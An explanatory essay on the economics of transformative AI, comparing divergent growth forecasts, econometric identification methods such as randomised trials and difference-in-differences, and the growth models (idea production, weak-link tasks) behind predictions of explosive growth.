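# Can economic theory about transformative AI be tested? Speculative modelling and empirical identification in economics

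## What is the dispute about?

The economics of transformative AI studies how an economy would work if machines did most of the jobs that people do now. AI is transformative if it would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Software that could do nearly all office work more cheaply than the people who do it now would qualify. No such economy has ever existed, so economists and AI researchers study it mainly through models, which are sets of equations describing how people, firms and machines behave. In a very simple model, output might depend on hours worked and the number of machines, and a researcher could then work out what happens to wages when the number of machines doubles. Researchers get very different answers from such models, and they disagree about whether any evidence available today could show whose model is better.

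### The gap in the forecasts

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, a research group that tests AI systems, compares fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to annual economic growth. Most look about ten years ahead. Twelve of the fourteen are 2.8 percentage points or less, and the lowest, from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 points. The other two are 18 percent, in a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 percent, from GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues built at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. Growth of 30 percent a year or more, about ten times today's pace, is called explosive growth. After ten years, an economy growing at 3 percent a year would be a third larger, while one growing at 30 percent would be almost fourteen times as large.

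The estimates in the list do not all measure the same thing. Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. A factory that produces 5 percent more with the same staff, machines and materials has raised its total factor productivity by 5 percent. Estimates of GDP growth also count the output that comes from extra investment. The figures of 18 and 30 are total growth rates in their models, although Cunningham lists them as added growth, but the difference hardly matters for numbers that large.

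Several of the twelve low estimates also share an input or a framework. Acemoglu started from two estimates: that AI can affect 20 percent of the tasks in the American economy, and that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. IMF researchers reused the 23 percent figure for Europe, the Penn Wharton Budget Model reused it for the United States, and a study for the European Central Bank adopted Acemoglu's framework. If the 23 percent figure is badly wrong, several of the twelve estimates are wrong too. The highest estimate is less of a forecast than it looks. Erdil has said that he does not personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, but that the model produces this figure "with some reasonable parameter values".

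Epoch presented GATE as a bridge between economists and AI practitioners, but Potlogea and Ho (2025) conceded at the same time, in *AI and explosive growth redux*, that the debate had shown "no sign of convergence". Forecasting tournaments and arranged debates have not produced agreement either.

### Output and productivity in late 2026

AI has become far more capable since most of those estimates appeared, and by late 2026 it had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Its effect on measured output is much harder to detect.

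The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 3.1 percent. Growth varies widely from quarter to quarter, though. In 2025 it was 4 percent in the second quarter and 0.2 percent in the fourth, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). For 2026 as a whole, the IMF expects growth of 2.3 percent in the United States and 3.1 percent worldwide, down from 3.5 percent worldwide in 2025, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

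Companies are spending heavily on data centres, which raises GDP, but by less than the amount spent because much of the equipment is imported. The national accounts don't record AI separately, so *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, estimates its contribution from categories such as software, computers and data-centre construction. The note finds that the contribution is meaningful but uneven from quarter to quarter, and reports only "limited signs of broad-based transformation" in output and employment. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its computers prove useful, so the investment boom is poor evidence for either side of the dispute.

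Output per hour worked is a better indicator. It rose 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 2.2 percent since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, but AI seems to explain little of this pickup. The Kansas City Fed (2026) compared industries, using data up to mid-2025, and found faster productivity growth in those that had adopted more AI. But adoption accounted for under 3 percent of the variation in how far each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s. Lichtenberg's *Fed study* (2026) reports that researchers at the St. Louis Fed examined nearly 490,000 corporate earnings calls and found no measurable rise in aggregate productivity. One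 of the researchers raised the possibility that the gains are real but the statistics cannot detect them.

The BLS release also puts the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, at 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Models in which machines replace workers imply that the labour share falls and the capital share, the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital, rises. But the labour share was falling long before people used chatbots at work, so the record low is weak evidence about AI.

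### Three meanings of "adjudicate"

Adjudicating between theories means choosing between them based on evidence that one predicts better than the other. In arguments about AI and growth, people use the word for three different tasks, and evidence that helps with one can be useless for another.

One way to test a theory is to compare its forecast for a given date with what happens. This works well for extreme forecasts but badly for small ones. If world output is not growing at something like 30 percent a year in 2035, GATE's default run was wrong, and even rough statistics will show it. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year would be too small to distinguish from measurement error in the national accounts. Between October and November 2026, BEA revised its growth rate for a single quarter by 0.9 points, about thirteen times as much.

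A forecast of *added* growth is also hard to test because added growth is measured against the growth that would have happened without AI, which nobody observes. This is a problem of identification. A research design or model identifies a quantity if it lets researchers determine a single value for it from the data. For example, if a company gives an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its call-centre staff, the difference in output between the two halves identifies the assistant's effect, because only chance decided who got it. For the United States as a whole, there is no such comparison group without AI.

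Choosing between models that fit the same past is a separate task, and past data may help little with it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the problem. It turns assumptions about AI into projections for the American economy up to 2030. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, it is 32 percent higher, growth has reached 15 percent a year and the labour share has dropped from 60 to 45 percent. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the muted effects in the labour market so far are as consistent with the early years of the extreme scenario as with the modest one.

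Models of this kind can easily fit the past because modellers calibrate them, choosing parameters that reproduce selected facts without formally testing the model. If a modeller sets the parameters so that workers start with 60 percent of income, every run begins at that share, whatever happens afterwards. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues share the same equations and differ only in their inputs, chiefly how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and how large the gains are on each task. A good part of this disagreement is therefore about the technology and has little to do with economic theory. Other disagreements do concern the equations. Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the ways in which automation and research could speed each other up, so their model cannot generate the runaway growth that other models can. Growth data cannot show whether this omission is a mistake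 while the feedback has no visible effect on output.

The remaining job is measuring one parameter on which a conclusion turns. The usual candidate is the elasticity of substitution, which expresses how easily one input can replace another: a café can swap one brand of milk for another almost freely (a high elasticity), while no amount of extra milk makes up for missing coffee (a low one). Suppose that output $Y$ comes from two equally important tasks, one done by machines and one by people, in amounts $m$ and $h$. With an elasticity of $\sigma$, a standard formula is

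$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, m^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, h^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Both $m$ and $h$ start at 1, and machines then do a hundred times as much while people do the same amount as before. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, total output roughly doubles, and even infinitely productive machines could not raise it beyond twice its starting level, because the human task limits output. If $\sigma$ is 2, output rises about thirtyfold. Korinek and colleagues set their elasticity at 0.5. They trace this value to one estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and note that published estimates range from below one to above one.

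A good measurement could matter a great deal, but it can settle a disagreement only between people who accept the model that contains the parameter. The two sides do not share the model behind Acemoglu's 23 percent. His result rises in proportion to that share, but even if firms profitably automated every task that AI can affect, the gain would be only about 3 percent over ten years. Anyone who expects explosive growth therefore has to reject the formula, whatever the share turns out to be. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) is more hopeful. It traces the gap between forecasts to three assumptions and treats each as a source of predictions that economists can already test. Economists would then not have to wait until 2035, but they would be testing whether the assumptions hold now, and the forecasts also need them to hold in an economy that nobody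 has seen.

### The NBER project and two worries

In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large network of mostly academic economists in the United States, held a conference at Stanford on the economics of transformative AI. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, reprints the organisers' instructions to contributors, who were asked to "suspend disbelief", assume that the technology exists, and think through what follows for their own field. One description of the technology that the organisers offered was a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems that match the brightest people in almost every kind of thinking and work 10 to 100 times as fast. Several contributors had built their careers on data, including the labour economist Betsey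 Stevenson and Jens Ludwig, who studies crime and social policy. For this conference they did speculative modelling, or something close to it. Speculative modelling means using a model to work out what would happen under conditions that nobody has observed.

The resulting volume has sixteen chapters. Pascual Restrepo models a labour market in which wages move towards the cost of the computing power that could replace a person, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Benjamin Jones works out how physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence. Charles Jones estimates that, in his baseline case, it would be worth spending around 16 percent of GDP a year to reduce the existential risk from AI. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre stay closer to ordinary empirical work and count 7.2 million American workers who are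 both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. A companion paper, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), sets out nine "Grand Challenges" for the field. Growth, innovation and income distribution are familiar subjects in economics. The other six are who holds decision-making power, economic rivalry between states, how information spreads, the dangers of AI itself, human well-being, and the transition to the new economy.

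The project stems from a worry that strict standards of evidence leave the largest questions unstudied. Experiments can identify the effects of today's tools, and Soto and colleagues note that they consistently find AI assistants make people more productive at particular tasks. But no experiment can assign half of the world's countries to an economy without human work. If economists published only what they could identify, they would learn a lot about assistants but leave Charles Jones's question to others, while governments kept answering it in practice through their spending. Policy also depends on which scenario is right. Korinek and colleagues argue that existing institutions need only small adjustments in the modest scenario, whereas the extreme one may call for new ways of getting income to people.

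Many economists now feel some of this urgency. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, reports that over 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement on AI in July 2026. The statement contained no set of predictions, and The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* calls it a confession that the signatories do not know what comes next. In *Economists, mobilize*, joelbkr calls on economists to take up the subject and anticipates that many will answer that they have little to contribute.

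The opposite worry is that theory about the long run will lose its connection to the real economy. With no data to contradict it, a model can last as long as people find it interesting, and its conclusion can become the premise of the next model. The introduction to the NBER volume contains an example. Agrawal and colleagues first write, of Restrepo's chapter, that labour's *share* of income approaches zero. They later describe a chapter on taxation by Korinek and Lee Lockwood as building on "Restrepo's demonstration that labor income approaches zero". These claims differ because labour's share can approach zero while wages rise, if total output grows faster than wages. A government could then still collect as much tax from wages as before. If labour income itself fell to zero, there would be no wages to tax. The slip is in a summary and may affect neither chapter, but in a field with wage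 data, someone could have caught it by checking the figures.

The editors answer the general charge by saying that the chapters are conditional. They grant that the timing and feasibility of such AI are uncertain, but hold that the possibility deserves rigorous analysis because its consequences would be so large. This answer covers the stated assumption that such AI arrives. Each model also needs other assumptions, such as how easily machines replace people or how fast firms can build more of them, and those are guesses about the same unobserved economy.

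## Why do many economists insist on tight identification?

Many economists would reject guesses of this kind even about today's economy, because they have seen too many confident estimates fail. *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (Leamer, 1983) illustrates the basic problem with the example of a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost and concludes that bird droppings raise yields. A second farmer credits the shade. Wherever there are droppings there is also shade, so the data fit both explanations equally well, and observing more such trees would not help.

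### What random assignment does

The same problem arises when firms choose their own technology. Suppose that 1,000 firms can buy a software tool that raises annual output per worker by $5,000. Half have good managers and would produce $120,000 per worker without the tool. The other half have bad managers and would produce $80,000. Good managers are keener on new software, so 400 of the 500 well-managed firms buy the tool, but only 100 of the 500 badly managed ones do.

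A researcher who sees only purchases and output will find that buyers produce $117,000 per worker on average and the other firms $88,000. The gap of $29,000 is almost six times the tool's true effect. Most of it has nothing to do with the tool, because the buyers would have averaged $112,000 without it. Write $D=1$ for a firm that buys the tool and $D=0$ for one that doesn't, $Y$ for its actual output per worker in thousands of dollars, and $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ for what it would produce with and without the tool. With $E$ standing for an average, the gap has two parts:

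$$\underbrace{E[Y\mid D=1]-E[Y\mid D=0]}_{29}=\underbrace{E[Y_1-Y_0\mid D=1]}_{5}+\underbrace{E[Y_0\mid D=1]-E[Y_0\mid D=0]}_{24}$$

The 5 is the tool's effect on its buyers. The 24 is selection bias, the difference that would exist between the two groups even without the tool. The researcher sees only the total of 29. Splitting it requires knowing what the buyers would have produced without the tool, which no dataset records. A sample of a million firms would give the same 29. Data on management quality would solve the problem here, because the researcher could compare well-managed firms with each other. In practice, though, the groups may always differ in some other way that nobody measured.

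Now suppose the researcher tosses a coin for each firm and gives the tool to the firms that get heads. Each group then contains about 250 well-managed and 250 badly managed firms. Average output is about $105,000 with the tool and $100,000 without it, and the gap is the tool's effect. Chance might put a few more well-managed firms in one group, so a single experiment could easily show a gap of $4,000 or $6,000. But this error shrinks as the number of firms grows, and the researcher can calculate its likely size. The method works even if the researcher doesn't know that management matters.

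### Substitutes for the coin

Economists can rarely toss the coin themselves, so they look for situations in which something close to chance decided who got what.

One approach uses an instrumental variable, something that changes who gets the tool but has no other effect on the outcome. Suppose the software company holds a lottery for discount vouchers. Among firms with a voucher, 70 percent buy the tool; among the rest, 30 percent do. Average output is $2,000 higher in the voucher group. Since the voucher changed the decision of only 40 percent of firms, the effect on those firms is $2,000 divided by 0.4, or $5,000. The calculation assumes that vouchers affect output only through the tool, which would be false if firms that were going to buy the tool anyway spent the money they saved on better machines. It also doesn't measure the effect on firms that would always buy the tool or never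 buy it.

Difference-in-differences compares changes over time between groups. If the tool goes on sale in Ohio a year before it reaches Indiana, and output per worker rises by $8,000 in Ohio and $3,000 in Indiana, the estimated effect is $5,000. Ohio's firms can be more or less productive than Indiana's to begin with, but the researcher has to assume that, without the tool, output per worker would have risen by the same amount in both states. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Similar growth in earlier years makes it more plausible but doesn't prove it.

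Regression discontinuity relies on a cut-off. If a government pays for the tool at every firm with fewer than 50 employees, firms with 49 and 50 employees should be nearly identical apart from the tool, so a jump in output at the cut-off measures its effect. The method fails if firms stay small to qualify, or if something else changes at the same cut-off, as in France, where many labour regulations start at 50 employees. The estimate also applies only to firms of about that size.

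### How the standard arose

In the early 1980s most empirical economists relied on regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one factor while holding other measured factors constant. The researcher decides which factors to include. Leamer complained that economists fitted many such models, perhaps thousands, and published the ones they liked, and that, as a result, "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analyses seriously".

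As a demonstration, Leamer used data on murder and capital punishment in 44 American states in 1950. A simple regression implied that each execution prevented thirteen murders. He then asked what analysts with different beliefs could find by dropping or combining the variables they doubted. An analyst who was sure only that punishment mattered could get any answer between about 1 and 23 murders prevented per execution. One who thought poverty drives murder could get anything from 26 murders prevented to 12 *additional* murders. Leamer concluded that the data could not support any belief about deterrence.

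Leamer's main remedy was to report how the answer changes across a range of assumptions. This is close to what economists now call partial identification, in which researchers report the range of answers that the data and weak assumptions allow instead of a single estimate. He also argued that experiments do not differ in kind from other evidence, because no experiment is entirely free of bias. Most economists instead looked for better research designs, and a test published three years later helps to explain why.

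LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, checked the usual methods against a case where the answer was known. In the mid-1970s an American programme called the National Supported Work Demonstration gave former prisoners, former drug addicts, school dropouts and women on welfare a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months. Administrators chose at random which qualified applicants got a place. After the programme, men who had been given a place earned $886 a year more than men who had not, and women earned $851 more (in 1982 dollars).

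LaLonde then set the control group aside and, as an economist without one would have done, drew comparison groups from national surveys and adjusted for the differences. For men, six comparison groups and seven methods gave estimates ranging from a loss of $15,578 to a gain of $1,714. No careful economist would have believed the $15,578 loss, which came from simply comparing the trainees with male heads of household across the country. But even after LaLonde controlled for all the available variables, the same comparison group implied a loss of $1,228. The experimental estimate for men was also imprecise, but its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) was $476, far too small to explain a miss of several thousand dollars.

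Routine checks can miss bad estimates and cast doubt on good ones. One such check is whether the trainees and the comparison group had similar earnings before the programme. LaLonde found a comparison group of women that passed this check and gave estimates that barely changed from one method to another, but the estimated effect was about $2,100 too high. For men, difference-in-differences estimates were mostly close to the experimental result, but a careful economist would have had good reason to distrust them. The men's earnings had dipped just before they joined and would probably have recovered without the training, so the parallel-trends assumption looked false.

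James Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that a fuller set of tests would have eliminated most of the misleading estimates. LaLonde had acknowledged that the data, with only one year of earlier earnings, ruled out some methods and tests. Still, Imbens and Xu (2025), writing almost forty years later, call LaLonde's conclusion "sharply negative". LaLonde reported that his findings had already contributed to a tentative decision to use random assignment in part of a large federal training programme.

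In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied to Leamer in an essay declaring that economics had gone through a "credibility revolution". They argued that empirical work had become more believable because researchers now looked for experiments, natural experiments and clear comparisons, and that Leamer's programme of varying the assumptions had contributed much less.

The credibility revolution has spread unevenly across economics. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, searched about 44,000 papers for the names of methods. In 2024, 63 percent of papers in applied microeconomics (labour, health, education and similar subjects) mentioned an experimental or quasi-experimental method. The share was 47 percent in finance. It was 39 percent in a group of macroeconomics and other fields, about the same as in applied microeconomics in 2008–2010.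 These shares count any paper that mentions a method, whether or not it uses it. Outside applied microeconomics, the growth comes overwhelmingly from difference-in-differences, while mentions of experiments, instrumental variables and regression discontinuity have grown far less.

Even a good design doesn't guarantee a true result. In *How Credible is the Credibility Revolution*, Lang modelled the statistics published in leading economics journals and estimated that 65 percent of the results that only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance were probably false positives, where the true effect was zero. Random assignment removes selection bias, but researchers can still test many wrong ideas, and journals can still publish the ones that pass by chance.

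### What the critics say

Some of the best-known critics of the new standard are Nobel laureates, among them Angus Deaton, Heckman and Christopher Sims. They doubt that the coin toss produces the numbers economists most need, though they don't dispute its arithmetic.

Part of their concern is external validity, meaning whether a result found in one setting holds in another. If the 1,000 firms were all American call centres, the experiment reveals little about German hospitals. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, Deaton and Cartwright (2018) argue that trials need few assumptions and little prior knowledge, which helps to convince a distrustful audience but also makes the results hard to apply elsewhere. Applying a result in a new place requires knowing why the treatment worked, and that knowledge has to come from theory and other evidence. In an earlier version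 of the paper, they warned that without a willingness to make assumptions, "all the credibility of RCTs [randomised controlled trials] is for naught".

Leamer's fertiliser example shows that the difficulty arises even on a single farm. If a farmer randomly gives some plots a fixed dose of fertiliser and others none, the farmer learns the average yield at those two doses. To find the most profitable dose, the farmer has to assume something about the shape of the curve relating yield to dose, because infinitely many curves pass through two points. Economists face the same problem when they model an economy in which machines do most of the work, because nobody has observed one.

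Angrist and Pischke accepted that every estimate is local, but argued that general knowledge comes from accumulating many of them. If a tool raises output in call centres, hospitals and law firms, it will probably do so in banks. They also argued, reasonably, that a theoretical model applies to every setting only because its author assumes that its equations hold everywhere. LaLonde's results show how large the errors from such assumptions can be. Accumulation works well for recurring questions, such as the effect of class size or a minimum wage, but helps much less with a change that happens once.

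Deaton and Heckman also objected that the search for clean designs determines which questions economists ask. In the voucher example, the design measures the tool's effect on firms that adopted it because of the discount. A government deciding whether to give the tool to every firm needs to know its effect across all firms. Deaton compared researchers who settle for such estimates to people who let a light fall where it may and then claim they were looking for whatever it shows. Guido Imbens replied in 2010 with *Better LATE Than Nothing*, whose title refers to the "local average treatment effect", the technical name for an estimate like the voucher one. He argued that a reliable answer for some firms is better than an unreliable answer for all of them. That seems right as long as the reader remembers which firms the answer describes.

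Economy-wide adjustment is harder to deal with, because it can make a perfectly run experiment misleading. Suppose the tool only helps firms take customers from their rivals. Firms with the tool gain $2,500 per worker, firms without it lose $2,500, and the experiment shows a gap of $5,000. If every firm then gets the tool, total output doesn't change. The comparison group was supposed to show what happens without the tool, but the tool had affected that group too.

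Heckman, Lance Lochner and Christopher Taber (1998) applied this reasoning to college tuition subsidies in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*. Studies that compare students who face different fees find that cheaper tuition noticeably raises enrolment. But a national subsidy would increase the number of graduates, which would shrink their wage advantage and lead some students to decide that a degree wasn't worth it. When wages could adjust in their model, the effect on enrolment was about a tenth of what the usual comparisons implied. That figure depends on their model, but any other estimate of a national subsidy's effect based on comparing students would also depend on a model.

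Researchers can get around part of the problem by randomising whole towns or markets, so that the experiment includes local competition. They cannot do this for national wages or interest rates. Sims made the broader case in *But Economics Is Not an Experimental Science* (2010), a reply to Angrist and Pischke. He argued that natural experiments are not really experiments, and that economists often use the phrase to avoid the hard statistical problems of data in which everything affects everything else. He thought that anyone who gives policy advice has to face those problems, and that Angrist and Pischke were especially wrong about macroeconomics.

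### Macroeconomics and its few cases

Macroeconomists study whole economies, so they have few cases to compare. The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War. Government and central bank policy is also far from random. Nakamura and Steinsson (2017) point out in *Identification in Macroeconomics* that the Federal Reserve employs hundreds of economists with PhDs so that its interest rates respond to everything happening in the economy. In 2008, for example, it cut rates sharply because a severe downturn was coming. A naive regression on that episode would suggest that rate cuts *reduce* output, for the same reason that the software tool looked six times as good as it was.

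Macroeconomists have therefore searched for policy changes that are close to random. Stock and Watson (2018), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Causal Effects in Macroeconomics*, call the growing use of such changes an exciting development. Nakamura and Steinsson, for instance, measure how interest rates move in the 30 minutes around a Federal Reserve announcement. Little else happens in that time, so the movement mostly reflects the announcement. This works well for measuring the effect on other interest rates, which react at once, but badly for output, which reacts over several quarters, because the surprises are small and many other things affect output in the meantime.

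When Nakamura and Steinsson asked prominent macroeconomists for the most convincing evidence that monetary policy affects the real economy, they most often cited large historical episodes. These included the Great Depression and the recessions of the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates to nearly 20 percent to bring down inflation. Neither episode isolates the effect of monetary policy. In 1937, for example, the government tightened its budget at about the same time as the Federal Reserve tightened monetary policy. Macroeconomists accept looser evidence when the event is large enough and the timing fits.

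Nakamura and Steinsson propose combining the two traditions by using well-identified estimates to test models, even if the estimates don't directly answer policymakers' questions. They call such an estimate an "identified moment", where a moment is any statistic that a model should reproduce. Ordinary calibration often matches models to simple facts, such as how much output fluctuates. A model's predictions about these facts depend on nearly all its assumptions, so when the predictions are wrong, it's hard to tell which assumption is at fault. A causal estimate can instead isolate one mechanism.

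Nakamura and Steinsson's main example is the question of how much national output rises when the government spends an extra dollar. The more credible estimates for the United States are mostly between 50 cents and a dollar, but two rival families of models can both produce numbers in that range, so Nakamura and Steinsson compared states instead. When the United States builds up its military, spending rises much more in California than in Illinois, because California has more of the factories that make the equipment. They found that each extra dollar spent in California, relative to Illinois, raised California's relative output by about $1.50.

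This regional effect is distinct from the national effect, because a national build-up may also raise interest rates and taxes, which affect both states and so drop out of the comparison. But each model also predicts a regional effect, and the standard textbook version of each family predicted less than a dollar. The evidence therefore favours models in which output responds more strongly to demand. In one such model, national spending can have a large effect when interest rates are already near zero and the central bank does not raise them in response.

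This method has limits that matter for AI. The result is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the causal estimate, and Nakamura and Steinsson stress that no single statistic can identify one correct model. Researchers can use a statistic to reject some models in favour of others, but only if the models make different predictions about something measurable. The regional estimate was useful because the models made different predictions about the effects of past military spending. A well-run experiment on an AI tool could help researchers choose between rival growth models in the same way, provided that the models make different predictions about the effects of AI at the scale on which firms use it now.

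## How do growth models reach such different conclusions?

Most growth models combine an equation for how research produces ideas with a formula for how separate tasks add up to total output. Economists who expect growth of 3 percent and AI researchers who expect 30 percent mostly use these same two components, and often disagree only because they put different numbers into them.

### Ideas that help to find more ideas

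The usual equation for ideas comes from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It gives the speed at which technology, $A$, improves:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

Here $R$ is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of discovery. If it is 0.5, doubling the number raises the pace by only 41 percent, because many researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ describes how existing technology affects further discovery. It is positive if better tools make discoveries easier, and negative if people find the easy ideas first, leaving harder ones.

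Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of technology, $\delta R^{\lambda}/A^{1-\phi}$. As long as $\phi$ is below 1, research effort has to keep rising to hold growth steady. If $\lambda=1$ and $\phi=-2$, for example, maintaining the same growth rate takes eight times as many researchers each time technology doubles. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast for long, so growth stays slow.

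AI researchers could, because better technology can increase their number. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the reasoning. Let $A$ measure how efficiently AI software uses computer chips. When $A$ doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. Putting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{m},\qquad m=\lambda+\phi$$

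where $c$ is another constant. Everything now depends on whether $m$ is above or below 1. Suppose that technology starts out growing at 20 percent a year. If $m$ is exactly 1, it grows at 20 percent forever. If $m$ is 1.2, growth rises to 25 percent after 5 years and 100 percent after 20, and $A$ reaches infinity after 25. If $m$ is 0.8, growth slows to 17 percent after 5 years and has halved to 10 percent after 25.

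Technology reaches infinity in finite time in the equation because each doubling takes less time than the one before. When $m$ is 1.2, the first doubling takes about 3.2 years and each later one takes 13 percent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 25 years. In general, if the initial growth rate is $g$, technology reaches infinity after $1/((m-1)g)$ years.

Ord notes that people who use such models typically expect them to stop matching reality before technology becomes infinite. Ord also shows that reaching infinity would require the time needed to design, train and test each new AI system to shrink towards zero. If that always takes at least a month, growth can keep accelerating, but there is no date at which technology becomes infinite. Growth also accelerates forever without reaching infinity if the pace of progress is proportional to $A\log A$ instead of a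 power of $A$. It therefore seems best to treat the infinity as a sign that growth accelerates, and to ignore the exact date. Technology can still improve greatly without an explosion. When $m$ is 0.8, it is 32 times better after 25 years.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Better AI raises total output only as far as the rest of the economy can keep up. Models capture this with a formula for combining tasks, a general version of the one for machines and people given earlier:

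$$Y=\left(\sum_i \alpha_i\,x_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $x_i$ is how much of task $i$ the economy does, $\alpha_i$ is a weight for the task's importance (the weights add up to 1), and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to $Y=1/\sum_i(\alpha_i/x_i)$.

Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, and $x_i$ starts at 1 for each. Machines then take over nine of them and do unlimited amounts of each. Those nine terms fall to zero, which leaves $Y=1/0.1=10$. Output cannot rise more than tenfold, however good the machines are, because the economy still needs the tenth task. Economists call such tasks weak links. With an elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling is only 2.7 times the starting level. With an elasticity of 1 or more, unlimited amounts of even one task would make output unlimited.

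As output approaches the ceiling, people spend a shrinking share of their income on what machines do. If machines do 100 times as much of the nine tasks as before, those tasks become so cheap that their share of spending falls from 90 percent to about 8 percent. If machines then do another 50 percent more, total output rises by less than 3 percent. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Computers may be an example. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) points out that machines have become about 100 billion times faster at calculation since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

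The ceiling is much higher if workers can change jobs. If everyone who used to do the nine tasks moves to the tenth, the economy can do ten times as much of it, and output can reach 100 times its starting level instead of 10. The ceiling limits how rich the economy can get but not how fast it gets there. If output rises tenfold in 15 years, it grows by 16.6 percent a year over that period, even if growth then stops. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count such a burst of output from rapid automation as one of three main drivers of explosive growth. The other two are a very rapidly expanding AI workforce and increasing returns, which mean that doubling every input more than doubles output.

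If machines can do the tenth task as well, no weak link remains, and machines can build more machines without waiting for people. Suppose that $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year, that their owners reinvest 20 percent of this, and that 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines and its output then both grow by 5 percent a year. If better technology allows the same machines to produce $100 of output, growth rises to 15 percent. Aghion and colleagues show that steady technical progress would then keep raising the growth rate. This doesn't require AI to do any research. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, whereas automating research alone might not.

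A common objection is that land, energy and minerals would run short. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where natural resources earn 5 percent of income and the elasticity of substitution between them and other inputs is 1. Growth then doesn't accelerate forever, but if total factor productivity rises by 1 percent a year, full automation still raises long-run growth from about 1.5 percent to 20 percent. Resources would limit growth much more if the elasticity were below 1, because other inputs would then be poor substitutes for them.

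### The same pieces in different models

Many recent models build on Aghion and colleagues, who put the two pieces together for AI. Their results cover almost the whole range of the debate. In one simulation, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at around 2 percent, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income when machines do nearly everything, because the last human tasks are essential and expensive. In another case, machines take over every research task, $\phi$ is above zero, and income becomes infinite on a definite date. That explosion does not happen if some essential research tasks always need people and the elasticity is below 1. With an elasticity of exactly 1, automating half of the tasks in production and research can be enough to cause one. The outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to how fast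 machines accumulate, and Aghion and colleagues admitted that "we do not have adequate knowledge on how to make these assumptions".

Epoch's GATE model emphasises the size of the AI workforce, which grows as firms buy more chips and improve both chips and algorithms. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in GATE can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do just 30 percent of useful tasks. Growth exceeds 30 percent only once AI can do about 50 to 70 percent of them. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so weak links limit growth, but fairly mildly.

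These results surprised Potlogea and Ho, who then tried to slow growth in the model. They assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less, that investors are unsure how far automation can go, and that displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three assumptions, growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

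Some of GATE's results are also hard to believe. It implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Its default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They suggest several reasons why real investment is so much lower, including expected regulation and the possibility that investors can see something wrong with the model. Because investment drives the rapid growth of the AI workforce in GATE, the gap between modelled and real investment is a reason to doubt the timing of its results.

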